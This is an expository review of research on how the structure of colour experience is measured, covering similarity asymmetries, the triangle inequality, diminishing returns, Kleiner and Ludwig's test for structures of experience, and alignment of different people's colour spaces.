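Epping and colleagues tested nine hues on 40 people. In each trial, a person saw one colour for a quarter of a second, then a blank interval of the same length, then a second colour, and rated how different the two colours were. Each person rated all 81 ordered pairs, including each colour with itself, four times. Order affected the ratings for six of the 36 pairs of different colours, but for only two after the team corrected for the number of tests. The asymmetries tended to go in the opposite direction to Rosch's.

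The team had also chosen colours they expected to produce asymmetries, so finding them in only two of 36 pairs suggests that the effect is small for colours. The effect may also come more from the task than from the colours. Participants had to remember the first colour while looking at the second, and the best-fitting model gave most of them a bias towards the second. When a separate group saw the two colours side by side, their average ratings were very close to those of the main groups.

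That model builds on *A quantum geometric model of similarity* (Pothos, Busemeyer and Trueblood, 2013). It uses mathematics from quantum theory, but this does not imply that quantum physics is at work in the brain. Each colour is represented as a direction in a space, and a person's state of mind as an arrow. The similarity of two colours is the squared length of the arrow after it is projected onto the first colour's direction and then onto the second's. Reversing the order can change this length, so similarity in the model can be asymmetric.

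Epping and colleagues compared the quantum model with a conventional scaling model that had an added bias for each colour. The conventional model fit the ratings slightly better, but it used nine adjustable numbers per person, while the quantum model used one. The quantum model did better after a standard penalty for extra adjustable numbers. This result is a reason to take it seriously as a model of how people rate colours in sequence, but it is weak evidence that the felt similarity itself is asymmetrical.

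Tversky's example against the triangle inequality was that Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba is similar to the Soviet Union because of its politics, but Jamaica and the Soviet Union are not similar at all. People compare the countries in a different respect each time. They could likewise judge one pair of colours by hue and the next by lightness.

Epping and colleagues also report violations for colours. They assumed, following Shepard's later work, that similarity *s* falls exponentially with distance, as in *s* = e^(−*d*). The triangle inequality then becomes

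*s*(A, C) ≥ *s*(A, B) · *s*(B, C).

To apply it, they converted each rating *r* into a similarity of (7 − *r*)/7. Many people's ratings broke the rule, more often than even the quantum model predicted.

But the rating scale could produce such violations by itself. Suppose someone rates red and green as 7 apart, the maximum, red and orange as 5, and orange and green as 4. The similarities are then 0, 2/7 and 3/7, which break the rule because 0 is less than 2/7 × 3/7. Treated as distances, the same ratings satisfy the triangle inequality, because 7 is less than 5 + 4. Anyone who gives one pair the maximum rating and the other two pairs less than the maximum will break the rule, however the colours look to them.

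Rankings of the differences cannot reveal a violation of the triangle inequality either. If A and C differ by 10, A and B by 3, and B and C by 4, the inequality is violated. Adding 3 to every difference gives 13, 6 and 7, which satisfy the inequality and keep the same order.

### Do small differences add up?

A stricter assumption than the triangle inequality is that when B lies on the shortest path from A to C, the distances from A to B and from B to C add up to the distance from A to C. This holds in flat space and in Riemannian space, which may be curved but is nearly flat in any small region, like the surface of the earth. Hermann von Helmholtz and Erwin Schrödinger both described colour space as Riemannian. If they were right, one could find the felt difference between any two colours by measuring thresholds everywhere and adding them up along the shortest path.

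Roxana Bujack and colleagues reported in *The non-Riemannian nature of perceptual color space* (2022) that adding up small color differences overestimates large ones. They call this effect diminishing returns. For example, the difference between black and white seems smaller than the sum of the differences between black and grey and between grey and white.

Their participants saw a shade of grey with another on each side, and chose which of the outer two differed more from the middle one. A single choice gives only a ranking, but the proportion of people who choose each way also indicates how easy the choice was. Suppose the outer greys are 5 and 7 units from the middle one in one trial, and 25 and 27 units away in another. If small differences add up to large ones, the gap is 2 units both times and the choices should be equally easy. If large differences look smaller than the sum of the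 small ones within them, the second choice should be harder, and it was. In *Proximity matters*, a commentary on the study, Brainard calls the test compelling because it rejects a very general form of Riemannian space, not just one formula.

Brainard also raises two doubts. The first is that the team assumed, but did not test, that the greys form the shortest path from black to white. In the square of four hues, the steps from red to yellow and from yellow to green add up to 2, while red and green are only 1.41 apart, because yellow is not on the straight line between them and not because any distance has shrunk. The shortest path between two greys could likewise go through a colour, though that would be odd. The second doubt is that the team pooled everyone's answers, so the pooled data might violate the rule even if each person's data would satisfy it.

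The analysis also assumes that people's judgments are equally noisy for large and small differences. If people judge large differences less precisely, the choice between 25 and 27 would be harder even if the perceived differences did not shrink. Hong and colleagues mention earlier work in which judgments did not necessarily become more variable with distance, so the assumption may be fair, but the conclusion depends on it.

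In *Diminishing Returns in Perceptual Color Space* (2025), Stark, Turton and Bujack repeated the experiment online with 755 people, using one series of colours from green to pink and another from blue to orange. They chose these series because two standard colour formulas and an earlier experiment on hue suggested that both were close to shortest paths, which partly answers Brainard's first doubt. People again chose less accurately as the differences grew. The amount of shrinkage differed between the two series, and a correction fitted to one predicted answers on the other less well. Adding up thresholds and applying the same correction to every total therefore cannot repair the old theory.

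This experiment also has a weakness, because participants learned after every trial whether they were "correct", and the team had admitted only people who did well in the earlier study. There is no independent fact about which of two colours looks more different, so "correct" had to mean agreement with an existing formula. Some participants may have learned to give the answers that were marked correct. The feedback doesn't obviously explain the shrinkage, since people who had learned the formula perfectly would have shown none, but a study of felt differences should not include such feedback.

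Bujack, Stark and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Color in the Light of a Non-Riemannian Space*, have since defined hue, saturation and lightness using only judged similarity. They define a grey as the colour closest to black among all colours of the same lightness. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026), where the team works, Schrödinger's theory had lacked a definition of the greys. But this definition is not experimental evidence that the greys form a shortest path.

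If diminishing returns are real, they count against building a quality space for experience from discrimination alone, because the small steps add up to more than the difference people report. Hong and colleagues still regard it as an open question whether they are real. A proper test requires knowing how discrimination thresholds vary from colour to colour, since the thresholds determine which path between two colours is shortest. Hong and colleagues have now measured this variation at one level of brightness, but the shortest path between two colours at that level may pass through lighter or darker ones.

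### Asking the same person again

Before interpreting small irregularities in a map, a researcher needs to know how much a person's answers change when they repeat the same judgements. Epping and colleagues had every participant judge the whole set of colours twice, and calculated how well the rankings in the two halves agreed, where 1 means perfect agreement. The median was 0.89 in the first experiment and 0.91 in another, both of which repeated the trials in the same order, and 0.83 in the experiment that shuffled the order for the second half.

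The team treats all three as high and the differences between them as unimportant. With 12 to 14 people in each group, the lower figure may well be due to chance. But we would also expect it if each judgment depends a little on the one before, because repeating the order repeats that influence. The shuffled figure is therefore the safer guide.

These numbers are also weaker evidence of consistency than they look. The set included every colour paired with itself, as well as very different pairs, and anyone will rate those consistently, so a person could change their mind about most of the difficult comparisons and still score well. People also completed both halves in a single session, so the figures don't show whether they would answer the same way a month later.

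Discrimination seems to hold up over longer periods. Seven of Hong's eight participants came for twelve sessions of about an hour and a half. The thresholds the model predicted for each person correlated well with those the team measured separately (0.84 on average). But each session mixed the two kinds of trial, so the agreement does not show how much a person varied between sessions. Koenderink and colleagues cite an older study that did repeat its measurements and found that the same observer's thresholds varied substantially between sessions.

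As a different check, Zimnicki and Rogers built a three-dimensional map for each participant from some of that person's choices, then used it to predict their other choices. A map that succeeds must have captured something stable about the person's judgments. This check also guards against using too many dimensions, because a map that has fitted the noise will predict new choices badly.

### Context and instructions

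Tversky also found that the similarity of two things depends on what other options are present. When people chose which of Sweden, Poland and Hungary was most like Austria, about half picked Sweden. When Norway replaced Poland, only about one in seven did, and most picked Hungary. The first set suggests a division between communist and other countries, while in the second the Nordic countries stand out as a group. A map with fixed distances between countries cannot reproduce both results.

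Epping and colleagues showed participants all nine colours at the start so that they could decide how to use the scale. This is sensible, but it means that a rating of 7 stands for the largest difference in that set. Scarlet and crimson would probably get a much higher rating in a study using only reds. Ratings from studies with different sets of stimuli are therefore not directly comparable.

Colour names also influence similarity judgements. In *A Quantitative Theory of Color Appearance Similarity Relations*, Komarova and Jameson had 52 observers pick the odd one out of three colours, and found that formulas based on light mixtures explained many but not all of the choices. Someone who sees two greens and a blue may pick the blue because it has a different name, even if one of the greens is nearly as close to the blue as to the other green. *Increasing magnitude of color differences amplifies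 category effects* found that these effects grow with the size of the difference between colours, so they should affect similarity ratings more than discrimination.

The background also affects the results. Hong's participants were best at telling colours apart when the colours were close to the background grey, and Koenderink's team warns that their map holds only for eyes adapted to the display they used. The instructions can change what people judge, since people can count lightness when asked "How different are these colours?" but not when asked "How different are these hues?" A study should report the exact wording, the background and the full set of stimuli.

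People may also answer from what they know about colours. In *A Semantic Space of Color Names*, three Russian participants learned made-up names for 20 colours, then rated how different the colours were while seeing only the names. After a little training, the map of their ratings showed four groups: violets, blues, greens, and yellows through reds. After more training, it showed the full colour circle. Participants who see the colours may rely on the same knowledge, so a colour circle does not by itself show that they were comparing what they were seeing.

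## Deciding whether a measured structure belongs to the experience

When a program fits a circle to people's colour ratings, a good fit doesn't establish that the experience of colour is itself arranged in a circle. A structure can summarise judgments well without corresponding to anything people experience. In a 2024 article, Kleiner and Ludwig propose a test that uses variations. The 2023 preprint includes an additional argument about distances.

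### The usual test

A mathematical structure consists of one or more sets, called domains, and of relations or functions on them. A ranking has one domain, the things it ranks, and one relation, "comes before". Most structures also have axioms that the relations or functions must satisfy. In a ranking, if P comes before Q and Q before R, then P must come before R.

According to Kleiner and Ludwig, researchers who justify attributing a structure to experience usually rely on two conditions. The elements of the structure's domains must correspond to aspects of experience, and the structure's axioms must hold. A colour map meets both conditions if its points stand for colours and its distances obey the triangle inequality and the other rules for distances. But ordering colours alphabetically by name also meets both conditions, because the order ranks colours and obeys the rules for an ordering,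 even though nothing about how blue looks puts it before green.

Kleiner and Ludwig show that the usual test accepts structures that contradict each other. Their example comes from topology, which describes how the parts of a set are connected without using distances. A topology on a finite set is a collection of its subsets that includes the empty set, the whole set, and every union and intersection of the collection's members. The set of red, orange, green and blue has sixteen subsets, which together form the discrete topology, where each colour is separate from the rest. Another topology has only four members: the empty set, red with orange, green with blue, and all four colours. Both topologies pass the usual test, which therefore implies that colour experience is both discrete and not discrete.

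The test also lets people redefine a structure as they please. If a set of distances passes, so does the same set with every distance doubled. One can even attach an arbitrary positive number *f* to each colour and replace the distance *d*(*a*, *b*) with

(*f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*)) · *d*(*a*, *b*).

Suppose three colours lie on a line at 0, 1 and 2. We assign the number 10 to each outer colour and 1 to the middle one, then multiply the distance between each pair by the sum of their numbers. Each outer colour is now 11 from the middle one, but the outer two are 40 apart, which violates the triangle inequality. Anyone who wants to keep these distances can drop that axiom from the list, and the new structure then satisfies the remaining axioms.

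Finally, none of these results required examining an experience. The argument about the two topologies works equally well for smells or pains. Kleiner and Ludwig call this a red flag, since a claim about experience should depend on what the experience is like. They keep the two conditions as requirements for a structure to describe experience, but add that a structure belongs to experience only if something in the experience corresponds to each of its relations and functions.

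### The definition

The definition starts from a set of experiences that one subject can have. Each experience *e* has a set of aspects, *A*(*e*). Some aspects need others, as a felt similarity needs at least two things that are similar. A variation from *e* to another experience *e*′ is a mapping

*v*: *A*(*e*) → *A*(*e*′),

which is partial because some aspects can disappear.

Kleiner and Ludwig next define what it means for a variation to change an aspect. Let *a* be an aspect that holds in *e* between the aspects *b*₁, …, *b*ₘ. The variation changes *a* if *a* does not hold in *e*′ between *v*(*b*₁), …, *v*(*b*ₘ). This can happen because *a* is gone, because it now holds between other aspects, or because one of the *b*s is gone.

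They define preserving a relation in a similar way. If a relation *R* holds between *b*₁, …, *b*ₘ, the variation preserves it there if *R* also holds between *v*(*b*₁), …, *v*(*b*ₘ). It preserves a function *f* if applying *f* and then varying gives the same result as varying and then applying *f*:

*v*(*f*(*b*₁, …, *b*ₘ₋₁)) = *f*(*v*(*b*₁), …, *v*(*b*ₘ₋₁)).

Changing an aspect is something that happens in experience, while preserving a relation is a matter of mathematics. A structural aspect connects the two. An aspect *a* is a structural aspect for *R* if, for every variation and all the aspects that *R* relates,

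the variation changes *a* if and only if it does not preserve *R*.

A structure belongs to experience if its domains are sets of aspects and each of its relations and functions has a structural aspect. If the structure is supposed to be a certain type, such as a ranking, it must also satisfy the axioms for that type.

### Three coloured chips

Kleiner and Ludwig apply the definition to someone looking at three coloured chips. The reference chip keeps its colour, while the other two can be any colour in some range. Suppose the reference is red, the left chip blue and the right chip orange. To most people, blue looks less like red than orange does. This felt relation is an aspect of the experience, and it holds between the blue and the orange, in that order.

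The proposed structure is an order on the colours. *x* < *y* means that *x* looks less like the reference colour, here red, than *y* does, so blue < orange. The order is a strict partial order if it meets three axioms: no colour comes before itself, no two colours each come before the other, and if *x* < *y* and *y* < *z*, then *x* < *z*. It is partial because two colours may look equally similar to red, in which case neither comes before the other.

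If the two chips swap colours, the variation maps blue to orange and orange to blue. The original order was blue < orange, so preserving it would require orange < blue, which is false. Preserving the felt relation would likewise require orange to look less like red than blue does, and it doesn't. The relation is still present in the experience, because blue still looks less like red than orange does. But it no longer holds between the left chip's new colour and the right chip's new colour, in that order, so by the definition it has changed.

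Replacing the blue with green and the orange with crimson preserves the order, because green looks less like red than crimson does. The same felt relation now holds between green and crimson. The table adds two more variations and shows what happens to the blue.

| Variation | Order | Felt "less like red" | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chips swap colours | Not preserved | Changes | Stays |
| Blue becomes green, orange becomes crimson | Preserved | Stays | Changes |
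| Blue becomes crimson, orange becomes green | Not preserved | Changes | Changes |
| Somebody covers the orange chip | Not preserved | Changes | Stays |

A structural aspect of the order must change in exactly those rows where the variation fails to preserve the order. The felt relation meets this condition but the blue does not, so the blue is not a structural aspect of the order, even though it belongs to the experience.

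The alphabetical order now fails, because it would need an aspect that changes whenever a variation breaks the order and at no other time, and the look of the colours contains no such aspect. This might be different for somebody who cannot see a colour without thinking of its name. Doubling every distance doesn't automatically give a structure of experience either, because the doubled distances would need a structural aspect of their own.

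The definition also rules out many pairs of incompatible structures. Suppose one relation treats all four colours from the earlier example as alike, while another treats only red and orange as alike, and green and blue as alike. Swapping orange and blue preserves the first relation but breaks the second, since red and orange become red and blue. No aspect can be structural for both relations, because the swap would have to both change it and leave it unchanged.

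Kleiner and Ludwig's general proof has a gap. It assumes that two incompatible structures always differ in at least one automorphism, which is a reshuffling of a set that leaves a relation intact. For example, one researcher might rank three colours by their likeness to red as orange, purple, yellow, and another as orange, yellow, purple. The only reshuffling that preserves either ranking is the one that leaves every colour in place, so the rankings have the same automorphisms even though they disagree about purple and yellow.

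Kleiner, in *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science* (2024), accepts that automorphisms cannot distinguish relations of this kind, but replies that such relations never have a structural aspect. This can't be right in general, since the order of the chips is such a relation whenever there are finitely many colours and no ties. The definition still works here, although the proof fails. If yellow looks less like red than purple does, the felt relation holds in the order the first researcher gives, so it cannot be a structural aspect of the second researcher's ranking.

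### Unity and the visual field

When I look at a street and hear a bus, the sight and the sound are parts of one experience. The philosophers Tim Bayne and David Chalmers explained this unity in 2003 by saying that for any set of a person's experiential states at a time, the person also has a state that includes them all. Kleiner and Ludwig derive a topology from this idea.

On this account, the togetherness of a set of aspects is a further aspect, which requires the members of the set just as a felt similarity requires the things that are similar. Mathematically, a set is treated as a one-place relation that holds of its members and nothing else. If a variation removes a member, the aspects are no longer together as that set, so the felt togetherness changes. The felt togetherness is therefore a structural aspect for the set.

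If every set of aspects had its own felt togetherness, there would be an infinite regress. The togetherness of the street and the bus would form a new set with them, that set would need its own togetherness, and so on. In *Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness*, Lee-Youngzie, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) take this regress as a reason to treat unity as a relation between the parts rather than an additional property. Kleiner and Ludwig stop the regress by claiming only that we experience some sets of aspects as unified, a claim they support by introspection.

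For vision, they say the unified sets are regions, meaning sets of positions such as those a window or its left half occupies. The whole visual field is a region, and the overlap and union of two overlapping regions seem to be regions too. With the empty set added, the regions satisfy the axioms for the closed sets of a topology, so the visual field has a topology that belongs to experience.

This is less secure than the example of the chips. A patch in the top left corner and another in the bottom right don't obviously look unified, except in the sense that I see both. There is also a problem if any two regions do together form a region. Two regions can overlap in a single position, so single positions will count as regions, and combining them gives every finite set of positions. If the visual field contains only finitely many positions, every set of positions is then a region, so the topology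 is discrete and doesn't distinguish positions that are next to each other from those that aren't.

### Distances

Most quality spaces use distances, which are real numbers. Kleiner and Ludwig argued in their preprint that no such space can belong to experience. The definition requires both domains of the structure to consist of aspects, so the numbers, like the colours, would have to be aspects. But real numbers are mathematical constructions. In the most common one, the square root of 2 is the class of all sequences of fractions that approach the same value as 1, 1.4, 1.41, 1.414 and so on. Nothing in the experience of two colours seems to be a class of sequences of fractions. They conclude that a space with real-valued distances doesn't even describe experience and can only be a tool.

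This argument is weak on its own. Mathematicians can also characterise the real numbers by the rules they obey, without saying what the numbers are made of. And we can describe a table's length with a real number, even though a table isn't a class of sequences either.

The preprint also considers whole-number distances, which it treats as simpler. It orders colours by their similarity to a reference and counts the steps on the shortest path from one colour to another. If neither colour comes before the other, the distance between them is infinite. These distances can violate the triangle inequality, although the preprint says they satisfy the usual axioms. Suppose yellow and purple look equally like red, and both look less like red than orange does. Yellow and purple are then each one step from orange, but infinitely far from each other.

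Kleiner and Ludwig's better reason applies to any kind of number. They doubt that anyone experiences two colours as being a particular number of degrees apart. People experience colours as more or less similar, but they produce a rating, such as 5 on a scale from 0 to 7, when an experimenter asks for one. This seems right, because using a scale from 0 to 70 instead wouldn't change how orange and red look.

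The published article omits the argument and uses distances only to illustrate what would follow if they belonged to experience. Kleiner's later paper says that we don't experience colours as a space with distances, but it also uses a colour space as an example and treats its numbers as felt degrees of similarity. Whether distances belong to experience therefore seems to be an open question even in these papers.

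Distances can still represent something people experience. Someone may see that red and green differ more than red and orange do, and doubling all the distances doesn't change that comparison. The representational theory of measurement, which Kleiner and Ludwig mention as a possible next step, studies when numbers can represent such comparisons. A researcher can therefore claim that people experience the comparisons, and can use the numbers to record them.

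### Applying the test

The proof that the order of the chips belongs to experience needs no experiment, which is a reason to be suspicious of it. Kleiner and Ludwig define *x* < *y* to mean that *x* looks less like the reference than *y* does, then ask whether the felt relation changes exactly when the order breaks. It must, because by definition the order holds wherever the felt relation does. The same proof would work for any felt relation. The claims that could be false are that people experience relative similarity and that it satisfies the axioms.

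The test is more informative if the order doesn't come from the judgments used to check it. A researcher could build a colour map from one set of judgments, rank the colours by their distance from red on the map, and then show people new sets of three chips. If purple is closer to red than yellow is on the map, but people see yellow as more like red, the map's order does not belong to their experience.

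Nobody can run every variation the definition covers. But if any mapping between two experiences counts as a variation, the definition is equivalent to a simpler condition, that the felt relation holds between two colours exactly when the order does. The definition is not met if the felt relation is missing from a pair where the order holds, because no variation could change the relation there. It is also not met if the relation is present in a pair where the order fails, because a variation could lead there from a correctly ordered pair, breaking the order without changing the felt relation. With red as the reference and thirteen other colours, a researcher can therefore check the 78 possible pairs instead of the 6,006 changes from one pair to another.

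This still covers only thirteen colours seen in one setting. If purple looks more like red than orange does on one background but less on another, no single order will fit both. It therefore makes sense to repeat some pairs on a new background or with the chips' positions swapped. As with imagined variation, some cases always remain untried, and a researcher who considers only experiences that a laboratory can induce can draw conclusions only about those.

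All the colours must also be present in one experience, because the felt relation holds between aspects of that experience. Some studies of similarity, including that of Epping and colleagues, show the colours one after the other. Such ratings concern relations between separate experiences, which Lee-Youngzie and colleagues distinguish from the structure within an experience. The ratings may still be accurate, but they don't show that anyone experienced a similarity between two colours as they saw them.

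Someone also has to say which aspects changed. This is fairly easy with the chips, since people can compare them while looking at them. Comparing an experience with the one before it is much harder, and people often miss large changes between two pictures separated by a blank screen. Tsuchiya, Saigo and Phillips (2023), in *An adjunction hypothesis between qualia and reports*, note that some theorists discourage formal research on qualia because reports are incomplete and inaccurate, while other researchers have learned a good deal from such reports. Their success is a reason to prefer questions people can answer well, but it doesn't justify assuming that people notice every change.

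Even a careful observer needs to know what counts as the same aspect. When green and crimson replace blue and orange, the aspect "less like red" stays. But if "much less like red" and "slightly less like red" are different aspects, a variation could change one into the other while preserving the order. The researcher has to decide this before starting, or they could defend any structure afterwards by changing the list of aspects.

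Transitivity, the third axiom, is an assumption. Kleiner and Ludwig say that whether it holds for felt similarity is an empirical question, and it could easily fail. For example, someone might compare chips with the reference by hue, and consider lightness only if the hues of two chips are within one step of each other. Three chips differ from the reference as follows.

| Chip | Steps away in hue | Steps away in lightness |
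|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 3 |
| Q | 2 | 2 |
| R | 3 | 1 |

P and Q are close in hue, so lightness determines the judgment, and P looks less like the reference than Q. For the same reason, Q looks less like the reference than R. But P and R are two steps apart in hue, so hue determines the judgment. R looks less like the reference than P, which makes the three judgments circular.

An experimenter can look for such circles by showing all three pairs. Finding one would mean that the relation is not a strict partial order and that no ranking can represent it. Felt similarity could still have structure, and on Kleiner and Ludwig's definition the relation could still belong to experience.

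### Whether relations can fix a quality

So far, we have taken the colours as given and considered only how they are related. Some researchers think the relations are enough to determine what each colour is like. *A relational approach to consciousness* (Tsuchiya and Saigo, 2021) bases this view on the Yoneda lemma, a result in category theory, the study of mathematical objects through their relations.

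A category consists of objects and arrows between them. Every object has an arrow to itself, and an arrow from A to B followed by one from B to C combines into an arrow from A to C. When three arrows are combined, the grouping of the steps doesn't matter. The Yoneda lemma implies that A and B are isomorphic, meaning interchangeable within the category, if and only if they have the same pattern of arrows to all the objects in the category, in a suitably systematic sense.

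In Tsuchiya and Saigo's simplest example, the objects are the experienced reds of a sunset, a crayon and a glass of wine, and an arrow means "nearly indistinguishable in colour". They suggest that we can characterise redness by its relations to all other experiences, even if we can't say what it is in itself. This could help with comparisons that are hard to make directly, such as whether red looks the same at the edge of vision as at the centre. One could compare the red seen in each position with many other colours and check whether the results match.

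Tsuchiya and Saigo also apply the lemma to a picture of a chequerboard with a shadow across it. Two squares are the same physical grey, but the one in the shadow looks much lighter. This fits the lemma, since squares that relate differently to their neighbours should look different. When they painted the neighbouring squares white, one of them saw the two squares as the same, while the other saw them as more alike but still different. Most people see no difference when all the surroundings are removed.

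Tsuchiya and Saigo admit that the lemma is unsurprising when there is at most one arrow from one object to another, as in these examples. The proof is that B has an arrow to itself, so if A has arrows to the same objects as B, A has an arrow to B. But an arrow from A to B means only that somebody judged them nearly indistinguishable, so the lemma adds nothing to those judgments.

The arrows may also fail to combine. In a long series of shades from red to orange, each shade may be nearly indistinguishable from the next, although the first and last look quite different. In that case there is no category, and the lemma doesn't apply. Tsuchiya and Saigo recommend a richer kind of category in which arrows have degrees. In the standard version for distances, the rule for combining arrows becomes the triangle inequality, which researchers would again have to test on people's judgments.

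The main difficulty is what "the same" means in the lemma. In a perfectly symmetrical colour circle with red opposite green, the relations distinguish the two, because red is close to orange and green isn't. But if we turn the whole circle halfway round, every colour moves to the place of its opposite and all the distances stay the same, so the relations show that there are two opposite colours but not which of them is red.

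Tsuchiya and Saigo discuss a similar objection about an imaginary creature called Karl. From Karl's behaviour we might infer that one of his experiences is more like a second than like a third, but this wouldn't tell us whether they are experiences of reds, greens or smells. Tsuchiya and Saigo reply that three experiences are too few, and that a quality depends on the whole collection of its relations. In support, they note that brain damage can remove all colour from part of a person's vision, but no clinical report describes a patient who lost only red.

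More relations would help. The actual arrangement of colours is probably less symmetrical than a circle, so exchanging red and green may always change some relation between colours. The clinical evidence is weaker, because we would expect the same pattern if the brain processed all colours in the same place. Even a completely asymmetrical arrangement faces an objection that the mathematician Max Newman raised in 1928.

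Newman was replying to the idea, in Bertrand Russell's *The Analysis of Matter*, that we know only the structure of the external world. He pointed out that any collection of things can have any structure, provided there are enough of them. For example, we could pair an itch with the taste of salt, the salt with a bang, the bang with the smell of petrol, and the petrol with the itch. In mathematics a relation is just a set of pairs, so these pairs are a relation, and under it the four experiences form a ring, just as red, yellow, green and blue do. If "colours form a ring" means only that some such relation exists, the claim is equivalent to "there are at least four colours".

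Kleiner points out that the usual test has this flaw. With humans, we can avoid it by saying in words which relation we mean, such as felt similarity of hue, but this isn't possible when a theory predicts a structure for an animal or a machine, as integrated information theory does.

Kleiner considers three ways to strengthen the test. The first requires some felt relation to exist for each mathematical relation, but the two might have nothing to do with each other. The second requires the felt and mathematical relations to relate the same number of things, but very different relations can each relate two things. The third requires them to respond to variations in the same way, and only this ties the felt relation closely enough to the mathematical one. The ring of itch, salt, bang and petrol fails this third requirement because no felt relation holds between exactly those pairs declared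 to be neighbours.

This is a good answer to Newman, but it gives little support to the view that relations alone fix a quality. Kleiner's first condition still requires the elements of the domain to be aspects of experience, so the definition takes the red and the green as given before specifying how they are related. William Seager and Godehard Brüntrup draw the opposite lesson from Newman's objection. They think it shows that consciousness must have intrinsic qualities, which no description of relations captures.

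Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026), in *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?*, take a different position, based on integrated information theory. They agree that qualities are intrinsic, but hold that every quality is a structure. On their view, for example, visual space feels extended because of how the experience is composed of parts, and red looks closer to orange than to blue because of the inner structures of the three colours. Similarity judgments are then evidence about those structures. Two experiences could also have the same relations to everything else and still differ. Hendren and colleagues think this view also answers Newman's objection, since the inner structure makes each quality what it is.

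The proposal is easier to accept for space than for colour. Anyone can attend to the left half of a view and notice that it is part of the whole. But Hendren and colleagues concede that introspection doesn't reveal such parts in redness, which just feels red. They hope to infer its inner structure from similarity judgments and knowledge of the brain, and for now they call the structure they propose for each colour a placeholder.

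Newman's objection also applies to inner structures. If redness has parts, we can organise them in any way their number allows, so we need a reason to say that one arrangement is the real one. For Kleiner and Ludwig, that reason would be a felt relation between the parts that changes exactly when a variation breaks the arrangement. We find neither the parts nor the relation when we introspect on redness, so any reason to believe in its inner structure has to come from the theory rather than from varying the experience.

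## Comparing the structures of different people

Suppose two people rate how different the same colours look, and both say that red and green differ a great deal and that red and orange differ only a little. Comparing their ratings pair by pair assumes that what one of them experiences when looking at a tomato corresponds to what the other experiences when looking at it. Anyone asking whether one person's red is like another's can't start from that assumption.

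Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, use alignment, which matches two quality spaces using only the distances between experiences within each space. One person's red may therefore match the other's green, or something between the other's orange and pink. They check which object produced which experience only afterwards, to see how the match came out.

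### Matching two sets of distances

Suppose Ann and Ben each look at a tomato, a lemon and a leaf. Ann's three experiences are *a*, *b* and *c*, and Ben's are *x*, *y* and *z*. Their judgments give these distances:

- Ann: *ab* = 1, *bc* = 2, *ac* = 3
- Ben: *yz* = 1, *xz* = 2, *xy* = 3

Ann's *b* is 1 away from one of her other experiences and 2 away from the other. Ben's only experience with those distances is *z*, so *b* must go with *z*. Likewise, *a* has distances of 1 and 3, so it must go with *y*, which leaves *c* for *x*. We can check this by trying all six possible matches and adding up the squared differences between the distances for each.

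| *a* goes with | *b* goes with | *c* goes with | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| *y* | *z* | *x* | 0 |
| *z* | *y* | *x* | 2 |
| *x* | *z* | *y* | 2 |
| *x* | *y* | *z* | 6 |
| *z* | *x* | *y* | 6 |
| *y* | *x* | *z* | 8 |

Suppose *a* and *x* are the experiences of the tomato, *b* and *y* of the lemon, and *c* and *z* of the leaf. The fourth row is then the object-by-object comparison. It shows that Ann and Ben disagree (the correlation between their distances is −0.5), but not how. Alignment shows that their structures are identical, and that the tomato has the same place in Ann's structure as the lemon has in Ben's.

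The method Kawakita and colleagues use, Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport, extends this to larger sets and to matches that are not one to one. Imagine that each of Ann's *n* experiences holds 1/*n* of a heap of sand. We move all the sand to Ben's experiences so that each of his also ends up with 1/*n*. Let Γ*ᵢₖ* be the amount that goes from Ann's experience *i* to Ben's experience *k*, let *D* stand for Ann's distances, and let *D*′ stand for Ben's. The method looks for the Γ that makes

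Σ (*Dᵢⱼ* − *D*′*ₖₗ*)² · Γ*ᵢₖ* · Γ*ⱼₗ*

as small as possible, where the sum runs over every *i*, *j*, *k* and *l*. A transfer costs little if experiences that are close together for Ann send their sand to experiences that are about as close together for Ben. In the example, the best Γ is 1/3 for each matched pair and 0 elsewhere, and it costs nothing. The match in the second row of the table costs 4/9, because the sum counts each pair of experiences twice and multiplies each squared difference by 1/3 · 1/3.

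We can try every match when there are only three experiences, but with 93 colours the number of one-to-one matches has 145 digits. A computer has to start from a random Γ and improve it step by step, and it can get stuck at a poor match that no small change would improve. Kawakita and colleagues therefore ran 200 searches for each comparison and kept the best match.

### Spaces with too much symmetry

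Alignment works for Ann and Ben because their distances are all different. If both had seen four hues at the corners of a square, eight of the 24 possible matches would preserve every distance, because a square looks the same after each quarter turn, with or without a mirror reflection. Only one of those eight pairs every hue with itself. A computer that picked one of them at random would match one hue in four correctly on average, no better than guessing, even though the two structures are identical.

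Small irregularities are enough to remove the ambiguity. If red and yellow differ by 0.9 instead of 1, only two of the eight matches still fit exactly. If red and blue also differ by 0.8, only the correct match is left. Actual colour space has such irregularities. Paßler and Doerig mention, for example, that blues can look darker than yellows. But if people's ratings vary by more than the irregularities, the computer may still return the wrong match.

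A low rate of correct matches can therefore mean that the structures differ, that they are too symmetrical, or that the ratings are too noisy. Researchers should also report how much the structures differ under the best match, since this difference would be zero for two identical structures even if they were symmetrical.

### Typical and atypical colour vision

Kawakita and colleagues recruited people online and showed them two coloured discs at a time for a quarter of a second. The analysis covered 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 of the 548 volunteers who said they were colour-blind. The team checked the colour-blind group by asking them to read numbers hidden in patterns of dots. It excluded people who could read numbers that a red-green colour-blind person should miss, and people who failed on numbers that anyone should see, since they might be pretending.

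The 93 colours make 4,371 pairs, counting each colour paired with itself. Nobody rated more than 162 of them, so the team could not build a map for any single person. It pooled 75 ratings from each of 128 people, about two ratings per pair, and fitted one map to the whole group. It then aligned that map with the map of another 128 people, and repeated this with 20 random pairs of groups. The table gives the average percentage of colours whose best match in the other group's map was the same colour, or whose best three or five matches included it.

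| Groups compared | Best match | Best three | Best five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Atypical with atypical | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical with atypical | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

Even among people with typical vision, half the colours were not matched to their exact counterparts, but nearly all were matched to a colour close to the right one. With 93 colours, a mismatch may just mean that a red was matched to the red next to it.

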